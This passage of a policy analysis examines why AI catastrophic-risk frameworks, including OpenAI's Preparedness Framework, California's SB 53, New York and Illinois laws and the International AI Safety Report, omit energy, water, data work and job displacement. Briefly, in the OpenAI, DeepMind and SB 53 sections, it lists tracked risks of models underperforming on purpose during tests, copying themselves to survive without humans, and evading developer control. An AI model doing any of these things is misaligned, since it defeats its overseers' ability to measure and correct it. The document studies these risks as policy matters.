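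Hendrycks and colleagues report that only about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues were relevant to safety, and that most of the others were about making AI more capable. They conclude that few researchers were working to make AI safer, and recommend that developers assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

These figures show that safety research was neglected compared with research on building more powerful AI. To justify leaving out environmental and labor harms, they would have to show that safety research was also neglected compared with research on those harms. That is plausible for climate change and unemployment in general, which whole ministries and academic fields study. It is much less plausible for data work, which rarely appears even in lists of AI harms. Someone could still argue that preventing extinction deserves the next dollar because it is so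 much more important, but that argument relies mainly on importance, and neglectedness adds little to it.

### The critics

Critics of this focus on extinction include the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), who argue in *AI and the falling sky* that existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from harms happening now. They blame technology executives, who have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products. They also blame longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority. They think longtermists are too similar to each other, and too Western, to represent humanity. In a short version, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they ask why anyone facing the end of the world would worry about biased algorithms.

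They don't want algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, displacement of human creative work, misinformation and loss of privacy to be neglected. This list includes part of job displacement but omits data work and AI's environmental footprint. They note in passing that AI might increase humanity's carbon footprint, because this could worsen climate change, which they treat as a separate existential risk. The short version mentions labor exploitation and calls for less "extractive" economies, but the extraction it describes is mostly the taking of people's data. So even these critics of the focus on extinction largely omit the same harms as Hendrycks and colleagues' overview.

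Jecker and colleagues don't measure whether attention has been diverted. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, in which 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58% said results could entrench bias. If anything, the poll counts against their claim, since the respondents were still worried about immediate problems in the year when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

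Their better evidence is that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism endorses deliberately moving resources from present problems, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risks. But the money would come from causes like malaria prevention, and it doesn't follow that anyone would otherwise have spent it on data workers or cleaner data centers.

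They also argue that someone who wants to halt AI because of existential risk should be at least as willing to act on nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. This demand for consistency is fair, but it depends on their assumption that these threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They conclude that people should take extinction risk seriously alongside other problems.

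Singh and Vale make a more radical argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They claim that people in poorer countries already face economic, military and environmental risks from AI that are as large and as morally significant as the predicted existential risks. Companies in rich countries may stop outsourcing work once AI is cheaper, and countries with weak safety nets may be unable to support people who lose their income. Mining for AI hardware and dumping its electronic waste also harm these countries.

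The essay's evidence is too thin for a claim this strong. Its main figures on jobs are reports that call centers used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% of the time by 2021. These figures measure companies' use of chatbots, not how many people lost work, let alone how many couldn't survive as a result. The environmental section relies mostly on predictions of what AI will "likely" do.

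Singh and Vale are more convincing about definitions. Existential risk normally means a risk to humanity as a whole, so a disaster could permanently destroy one people's way of life and still not count. If the sea covered the Maldives, Maldivians could never recover their country, but humanity's potential would be almost unaffected. Singh and Vale propose counting widespread misery and ecological collapse as what Bostrom calls a "flawed realization", a future in which humanity develops advanced technology in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. To qualify, the misery and collapse would have to be permanent, and Singh and Vale don't show that they would be.

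They also offer an explanation, borrowed from the researcher Karin Kuhlemann, for why lists of catastrophes favor some risks. Kuhlemann calls a risk "sexy" if it is sudden, easy to picture, connected with technology and clearly within one academic field. A rogue superintelligence fits this description well, but falling wages in outsourcing firms and slowly rising emissions don't.

Other critics focus on institutions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think the most influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented, including environmental ones. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie suggest how this could happen in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from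 each other about where to direct it, so a society tends to focus on a few things at a time. One of the three is a vice president at Google, so criticism of extinction talk also comes from inside the technology industry.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that society can work on both kinds of risk at once, as it does with different diseases, or with climate change and nuclear war. They add that reducing present risks such as inequality and surveillance also reduces future ones. They are right about society as a whole, but this doesn't answer Richards and colleagues, because a newspaper's front page or a legislature's calendar has limited room.

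### Does attention to extinction displace attention to present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates the steps in the distraction claim, each of which can fail. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment in AI, makes technology executives more prominent in debates about regulation, and frames AI's dangers as abstract and far away. The claim holds only if talk of extinction has these effects and they draw attention away from present harms.

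The argument that fear of AI distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment looks doubtful at both steps. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear, and it is unclear why more investment would make people pay less attention to present harms. On this analysis, the other two effects are more plausible. Executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms, and so could warnings that concern only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down present problems. Hendrycks and colleagues' overview does neither.

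The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 10,800 participants in total, according to Hoes. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial, then answered questions about their concerns.

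Headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hoes listed the current threats as bias, misinformation and job loss. So the experiments provide evidence about only one of the four harms, job loss. The results could differ for energy use, water use and data work because fewer people know about them. Someone who already worries about losing a job to AI may be harder to distract than someone who has barely heard of data workers.

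The LessWrong post goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and describes the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

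Opinion data can't settle that question because money and legislative time are limited in a way that concern is not. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about job loss. But a foundation that spends a fixed budget on preventing extinction has less left for data workers, and a committee that devotes its session to rogue AI has less time for data centers, even if everyone involved cares about both. An experiment that shows headlines to individuals also can't test what would happen if newspapers printed fewer stories about present harms. Most participants were members of the public, who don't write laws or award grants.

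Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages focused on nearby harms such as disruption to employment. If they are right, advocates worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about jobs, but less reason to talk about a distant data center's water use.

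A survey that forces people to choose among risks comes closer to how institutions set priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked the three AI risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralization of power (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%), followed by loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Neither environmental harm nor job loss was in the top five.

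This is only weak evidence of displacement. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%, and even the top-ranked risks were not dominant by comparison. Disinformation, which is also a present harm, ranked high. The survey has no round from before 2023, so it cannot show whether environmental harm and job loss would have ranked just as low if nobody had warned about extinction. The experts may have thought these harms less serious over five years.

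Grants are more direct evidence about funding, and those made in 2023 did not show the decline critics feared. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing that year, so these groups might have received more without the debate about extinction. A few grants also can't show whether funders later shifted their priorities.

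In 2023, governments differed in how much attention they gave to AI harms other than catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said they considered other harms important but were leaving them to others. A poll of their opinions would therefore have shown no sign of distraction, but the summit still gave less time to job displacement than to losing control of AI.

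## Harm thresholds at OpenAI and in California law

Hendrycks and colleagues could leave "catastrophe" without a number because they were writing for a general audience. A company deciding whether to release a model and a legislature writing an enforceable law need a more definite standard. OpenAI has published five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it, and California law sets thresholds for deaths and damage. Both exclude AI's environmental footprint, data work and job displacement, but often for reasons other than the size of the harm.

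### OpenAI's five tests

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms, and that it set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

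When OpenAI thinks a capability could cause severe harm, it can make that capability a "Tracked Category" and measure it for each release the framework covers. The risk has to be:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI (the most advanced AI) makes possible.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
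- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario would reach the threshold for severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could produce the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

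Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

These tests may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 tests were apparently still in force on November 17, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card uses the same three categories, and the GPT-6.2 launch post, which ptd (2026) quotes in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, links to the announcement of the 2025 version.

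Whether OpenAI's framework lists a risk can determine whether the company pauses training over it. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after finding that a model called Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The framework contains no provision that could lead OpenAI to pause training because of a drained aquifer.

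OpenAI's framework is about capabilities. The environmental footprint and data work come from making and running a model, so they are excluded before the first test. Applying the five tests to them anyway shows whether these harms would have qualified if OpenAI had started from something other than capabilities.

| Test | Environmental footprint | Data work | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
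| Measurable | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |
| Severe | Fails for one model, may pass for the industry | Depends on what "grave injury" means | Passes if large forecasts are right |
| Net new | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Carbon arguably passes | Mostly fails | Depends on the reading |

### The environmental footprint

The footprint is a plausible cause of severe harm, since scientists understand very well how burning gas and coal warms the climate. It fails the measurability test, even though electricity is much easier to measure than the risk of a bioweapon, because OpenAI asks for a *capability* evaluation. Testing how well a model writes code doesn't show where its electricity came from.

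Severity takes some arithmetic. The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. Suppose each kilowatt-hour emits 0.45 kg of CO₂, which is close to the average for the world's power grids. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne does about $190 of damage, counting future harm to health, farming and property. Then:

485 billion kWh × 0.45 kg = about 218 million tonnes of CO₂

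218 million tonnes × $190 = about $41 billion a year

The agency's estimate ranged from $120 to $340 a tonne, depending on how much weight it gave to future generations. Even at $340, the total is only $74 billion, which is below "hundreds of billions".

This is an upper bound on AI's share of the damage from electricity, because most of what data centers do isn't AI. De Vries-Gao, whose water estimate appeared earlier, estimated that AI systems emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2025. At $190 a tonne, that is $6 billion to $15 billion.

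The IEA's growth figures provide a check on this. Data centers' total electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, while use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. If AI-focused centers accounted for all the growth, they used about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. Their share could have been higher only if other data centers' use fell. Using a 44% share in the calculation gives $18 billion, a little above the top of de Vries-Gao's range.

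The climate damage from one year of AI's emissions falls well short of the financial threshold. But OpenAI doesn't say over what period to count the damage, and carbon damage adds up. If the IEA's newest forecast is right, with AI causing three quarters of the growth in electricity use to 2030 and carbon per unit of electricity falling by 15%, AI would do roughly $33 billion to $41 billion of climate damage in 2030 alone. The total since 2025 would pass $200 billion in the early 2030s.

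The threshold for deaths is easier to reach. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of CO₂ emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat by 2100 if future emissions are high, and a little under half as many deaths with much stronger climate policy. Applying both rates to de Vries-Gao's range gives between 3,500 and 18,000 deaths from AI's 2025 emissions. These figures are very uncertain because they rely on a model of how future people will cope with heat.

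That result depends on counting the whole industry, but OpenAI assesses its own models, usually one or a few at a time. A training run that used 100 million kilowatt-hours would emit about 45,000 tonnes, causing under $9 million in damage and perhaps five to ten deaths. No single training run's footprint is therefore severe enough to meet the threshold, though the footprint of AI as a whole may be.

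OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test excludes fewer environmental harms than it seems to. Climate damage is slow, but a risk can qualify by being either immediate or irremediable, and CO₂ stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Removing it from the air by machine costs several hundred dollars a tonne, more than the $190 in damage this would prevent. Sea walls and air conditioning can prevent some of the harm from warming, but "a lack of feasible measures to remediate" describes much of the rest quite well. Most of the water use fails the test because rivers and reservoirs refill, though some aquifers take thousands of years to do so.

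The "net new" test clearly rules out the carbon footprint. Power stations and aircraft emitted far more CO₂ than this before 2021 without frontier AI, so the footprint would fail the test even if AI's emissions grew tenfold.

This test makes sense for weapons, because withholding a model doesn't stop an attacker who can already build a bioweapon from textbooks. It doesn't work for carbon, because emissions from different sources add together. Another industry's emissions don't make AI's any less harmful, and not running a model avoids the emissions that running it would add. OpenAI could still reasonably say that a framework for dangerous capabilities is the wrong place to manage emissions, but that argument is about who should be responsible, and the fact that the harm isn't new doesn't support it.

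### Data work

Data work fails more of the tests, and more clearly. Low pay and insecure contracts hurt people, but they seem unlikely to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If, for illustration, five million data workers each lost $5,000 a year to unfair pay, their combined loss would be $25 billion a year.

The case that the harm is severe is stronger if "grave injury" includes lasting psychological injury. If the workforce is in the millions, thousands could conceivably have suffered serious trauma from the material they review. OpenAI's framework doesn't define grave injury, so it's unclear whether psychological injury counts.

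Even on that reading, data work would fail two other tests. The harm isn't net new, because people were labeling images and moderating disturbing content for low pay before 2021. A capability evaluation also can't detect it, because two equally capable models could come from workers with very different pay and conditions. Most of the harm can also be remedied. A developer can raise pay, limit exposure to disturbing material and pay for treatment, although treatment doesn't always work.

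That last point supports leaving data work out of a list of catastrophes, but it also suggests the harm would be cheap to fix.

### Job displacement

Job displacement, by contrast, results from capabilities, so it is the kind of risk the framework is supposed to assess. It also comes much closer to meeting the framework's criteria.

OpenAI already measures how well AI can do the work of one group, research engineers. Its "High" threshold for AI research is an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released model to reach this level, according to the launch post that ptd quotes. OpenAI tracks this because AI research could advance faster than its safeguards, but the framework doesn't consider what happens to the engineers.

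OpenAI also has a broader test, GDPval, published in 2025, which compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. It is relevant to job displacement but may not track it closely enough to satisfy OpenAI's wording. An employer can't always replace a person with a model that can do many of that person's tasks, and the decision also depends on laws, customers and the cost of reorganizing.

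Whether job losses from AI would be severe enough to meet the threshold depends on which estimate is used. If each displaced worker loses $60,000 in pay over a year, the 208,000 layoffs that Goldman Sachs counted would cost those workers about $12 billion, far below the threshold. At that rate, losses of $200 billion would require about 3.3 million people to be out of work for a year. Goldman also forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, or more than 14 million people in the United States. Their losses would reach the threshold if each was out of work for about three months.

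OpenAI doesn't say whether economic damage means total losses or losses minus gains. The distinction matters far more for job displacement than for a pandemic, which makes nearly everyone worse off. When displaced workers lose pay, employers save the money and customers may get lower prices, so a country could become richer while millions of its workers became poorer. Someone could therefore object that lost pay isn't economic damage.

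Job displacement probably passes the "net new" test. Machines have put people out of work for centuries, but nobody could have automated such a wide range of office work with 2021 software at any price.

OpenAI's last test concerns the delay between an outcome and its harm, and doesn't specify how quickly the outcome must arrive. Read literally, it might not exclude job displacement, because if mass unemployment is the outcome, people feel it as soon as their pay stops. Job losses could also come quickly if companies save them for a recession, as Goldman's Briggs expects. Most readers would still take the test to exclude job displacement, because layoffs spread over years and governments can respond with benefits and retraining. OpenAI probably had sudden disasters in mind, in which case job displacement would be too slow to qualify.

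None of the five tests, then, gives a decisive reason to leave out job displacement. OpenAI could also have put it in its "Research Categories", a second list for capabilities that don't pass the five tests but could "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI promises to develop scenarios for these capabilities and ways to measure them. The five current categories include models that underperform on purpose during tests, models that copy themselves and survive without human help, and nuclear threats. Mass automation seems to fit the list's description, particularly the word "contribute". OpenAI doesn't explain why it left mass automation off the list.

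### What OpenAI and other companies do with social harms

OpenAI has used the criteria to remove a social harm before. The first version of the framework tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and actions, but the second dropped it on the grounds that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the capability. The same could be said of job losses, since governments pay unemployment benefits but only the developer can test a model before its release.

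Persuasion later returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was published in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Still, the risk had failed OpenAI's own criteria, so its return suggests that legal requirements can put a social harm back on a company's list even when the company's own criteria exclude it.

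Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks treat environmental and labor harms much as OpenAI's does, with no category for energy, water, data work or lost jobs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, described catastrophic risk in terms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model, nearly the same threshold as OpenAI's. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that resist control. It is broader than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on manipulation. The companies may be copying each other to some extent, since OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. Anthropic also studies AI's effects on work through its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use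 its models, but no result in those reports obliges it to hold a model back.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much lower threshold. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses.

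The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

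The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't contribute materially. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

California's thresholds are low enough that size alone excludes very few environmental and labor harms. Its $1 billion threshold for property damage is at most half a percent of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". AI's carbon emissions in 2025 did an estimated $6 billion to $15 billion of damage, though much of that is to health and farming, not property. If trauma counts as a serious injury, a single large outsourcing firm could injure more than 50 data workers, enough to meet the law's threshold for injuries.

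The single-incident condition excludes most of these harms, because emissions, low pay and layoffs are gradual or spread over many employers. The more important limit is that SB 53 covers environmental harm caused by a model's actions, but not harm from building and running the model. If a gas plant built to power a data center exploded during a training run and killed 60 people, that would be a single incident with enough deaths, and the developer's work would have contributed to it. It still wouldn't count, because the model hadn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. If the model itself hacked a water utility and poisoned a river, the environmental damage would count toward the total.

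Requiring an incident is practical for reporting, because a deadline needs a starting date. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An industry's emissions don't become a catastrophe on an identifiable day. But this reason doesn't apply to the law's other duties, which could cover slow harms. Large developers must also publish a risk framework, review it every year and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

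Labor and the environment have minor roles in SB 53. The law sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "sustainable" among the qualities it should promote in AI. Three of the consortium's 14 members represent labor organizations for affected workers. The law's opening mentions climate science and wildfire prevention as areas where AI could help.

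Legislators seem not to have removed environmental footprint or job displacement from SB 53 as part of a compromise. The committee's analysis lists the main changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and none removes either harm. One of the changes excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Many data workers are contractors, but they might not have qualified anyway, since the protections now cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Labor groups supported the bill despite these limits.

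OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the California law slightly more narrowly than the law is written. The framework mentions more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses, but the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI introduces these cases with the word "including", so it may not intend the difference.

### New York and Illinois

New York is one of two other states that have followed California closely. Its RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments replaced this with "catastrophic risk" and California's figures. The new definition includes the single-incident condition, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.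 Cooley notes that the amended act relies on the same general kinds of model conduct as before. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's change made the law stricter in one respect by lowering the casualty threshold, but it did not address the harms that both versions leave out. Even a threshold of one death would exclude a data center's water use as long as the law counts only harm caused by certain kinds of model conduct.

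Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. According to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), its main addition is a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Audits should make companies' safety reports more trustworthy, but an auditor of safety practices has no particular reason to examine a company's water use or its contracts with outsourcing firms.

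These definitions are deliberately narrow. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. States can address other harms in separate laws, and a narrow definition of catastrophe is harmless if they do.

### Whether other California laws cover the omitted harms

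In 2025, California lawmakers proposed SB 53 and separate bills on data centers and AI at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, but the other bills were much less successful.

AB 93, by Assemblymember Diane Papan, would have required a data center's owner to give the local water supplier an estimate of its expected water use before applying for a business license, and to report its actual use when renewing the license. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, writing that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the sector without understanding the full effect on businesses and their customers.

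This is a weak reason, because SB 53, which he had just signed, also requires companies to report on their operations, and those reports are much more complicated than a record of water use. The two laws would have applied to different companies, and smaller data center operators might have found reporting harder than OpenAI would. But an operator already knows how much water it buys, and without that information officials can't easily tell whether a stricter rule is necessary.

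AB 222, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required data centers to report their energy use, but it stalled in the legislature. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the committee that analyzed SB 53.

Newsom did sign SB 57, by Senator Steve Padilla, after the legislature had weakened it. Padilla originally wanted a special electricity rate for data centers, so that other customers wouldn't pay for the power lines and equipment the centers need. The final version lets the state's utility regulator study whether data centers are shifting costs onto other customers. The study could eventually help households with their bills, but the law doesn't limit emissions or water use.

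The main bill on work was SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by Senator Jerry McNerney. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions such as hiring, pay and discipline, and barred them from relying solely on software to fire or discipline someone. Newsom vetoed this too. He agreed that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the notice requirements would apply to even the most innocuous tools and that the restrictions were too broad. He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked.

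The veto of SB 7 is easier to defend, because other regulators were addressing part of the same problem. The privacy agency's rules give workers some rights to notice and information when a business uses automated technology to make important decisions about them, and California's civil rights regulators had separately adopted rules against discrimination by such systems. But neither those rules nor SB 7 would have done much about job displacement, because they concern workers managed by software, not workers whose jobs have been eliminated.

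In 2025, California was quicker to regulate catastrophic risks than to collect basic facts about harms already happening. These results don't indicate what the state will require in the long run, because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session and lawmakers could return to all of these subjects in 2026.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. SB 253, which Newsom signed in 2023, requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, with the first reports due in 2026. That should include the largest AI developers. But the reports give a total for the whole company, so they won't show how much of Google's emissions come from AI. A developer that rents its servers can also count most of the servers' emissions as supply-chain emissions, which companies don't have to report until 2027.

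People who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits whether or not AI was the reason, and large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. These protections cover the harm better than anything OpenAI could put in a framework. But they were designed for ordinary recessions and factory closures, and may not be enough if AI keeps people out of work for years. They also don't help freelancers who gradually stop getting commissions, or graduates who never found a first job.

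Data workers have the least protection, because many live outside the United States, where California's labor laws don't apply. The state could still require disclosure from the companies that buy their work. Since 2012, it has required large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. SB 53 could have required similar disclosures from AI developers about the people who label their data.

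## The International AI Safety Report drops environmental impacts

Laws and company frameworks have to be narrow enough to enforce. The *International AI Safety Report* has less reason to leave things out, because it summarizes evidence and doesn't recommend policies. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support it, and about 30 of them nominate experts to advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

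The first full edition, published in January 2025, had chapters on jobs and the environment. The second, published in February 2026, still covered jobs but dropped the environment, bias, privacy and copyright. The change is useful to study because the second edition gives reasons for it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues never explained their omissions.

### The 2025 edition on the environment

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists six "systemic risks": harm to the labor market, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. "Systemic" here refers to the wider social effects of AI use, not to the European Union's legal category for the most capable models. Critics of the EU's draft code of practice later cited this list.

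The environmental chapter is about eleven pages long, two more than the chapter on jobs. It calls AI a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to environmental harm, and estimates its share of emissions by multiplying two figures:

about 1% of energy-related emissions (data centers and data networks) × 10–28% (AI's share of data centers' energy) = 0.1–0.28%

This method is crude because it applies AI's share of data centers' energy to data networks as well, which used about as much electricity as data centers and probably carried little AI traffic. That makes the result too high, but some of the emissions data came from 2020, before the boom in generative AI, which makes it too low. These errors seem to have roughly canceled out, since De Vries-Gao's later estimate for 2025 works out to about 0.09% to 0.2% of the world's energy-related emissions.

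The chapter better explains why the footprint keeps growing. The energy needed for each unit of computation was falling by about 26% a year, but the computing used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year, which implies that the energy used for training was roughly tripling annually (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Google reported emissions of 14.3 million tonnes in 2023, 48% more than in 2019, and attributed the rise to data centers and the spread of AI through its products.

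Bengio also reports that training Meta's Llama 3 family, four models released in 2024, emitted 11,380 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. Meta bought an equal amount of renewable energy to compensate, but it is hard to verify that such purchases prevent emissions. Training also uses less energy than running the finished models. In 2022 Google and Meta reported that 60–70% of their AI energy went to running models, and most developers didn't disclose the energy use of the models they sold.

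The chapter cites a badly wrong forecast that data centers' electricity demand would rise from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. The IEA now expects demand to reach that level in 2030, and recent estimates for 2026 are closer to 565 TWh. The older forecast included cryptocurrency mining, but adding mining to the recent estimates wouldn't close the gap. The chapter does warn that projections vary widely, and gives a range of 270 to 930 TWh for the United States alone in 2030.

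Data centers also use a larger share of electricity in some places than they do globally. In Ireland, they used over 20% in 2023. The chapter distinguishes water withdrawal (what a facility takes) from consumption (what it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates). An Intel chip plant in Arizona withdrew about 10.6 billion liters in 2023 and consumed 1.9 billion. The chapter cites researchers who think AI's water consumption could reach trillions of liters by 2027, but notes that scientists still dispute the methods.

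Cutting carbon emissions can also conflict with saving water. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon but need more cooling water than gas plants, and purifying water for reuse takes electricity. A government that looked only at emissions could make a water shortage worse, so a report that covers both has some value.

### The 2025 edition on jobs

The jobs chapter relies more on forecasts. It cites an estimate that today's AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" here includes people who become more productive and earn more. In another estimate, the share of women's jobs at risk from automation was twice the share of men's.

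The chapter's best evidence of actual harm comes from an online marketplace for freelancers. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted there by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other studies found benefits for employers and some workers. Customer service agents became 14% more productive with AI, and programmers finished a sample task 55.8% faster.

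Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Bengio says AI agents, which can complete long sequences of tasks without supervision, could speed up the disruption. AI capability was therefore already central to the jobs chapter in 2025, which helps explain why the chapter was kept.

### Dobbe's criticism

A week after the 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe complains that the report lists risks without discussing how complete the lists are or how the writers decided what to include.

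The complaint is fair, although Bengio's team did say they weren't trying to assess every effect of AI on society. A reader couldn't tell why copyright had a chapter and addiction to chatbots didn't, or whether governments had asked for certain topics. Without a stated rule for including risks, it is also hard to object when a risk is dropped.

Dobbe's broader argument comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organizations acting together. In this view, nobody can judge safety by examining an AI model alone, because safety also depends on operators, managers, laws and the public. Dobbe praises the 2025 edition for mentioning system safety, but thinks it still treats safety mainly as a technical problem. Dobbe also links AI to ecological crises, citing American plans to power new data centers with fossil fuels.

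System safety gives a good reason to look beyond the model, but it doesn't provide a list of risks, because someone still has to decide where the system ends. If it includes power stations, it could also include the gas fields that supply them, and a report that kept extending its scope this way could not be finished.

### The reasons for narrowing the 2026 edition

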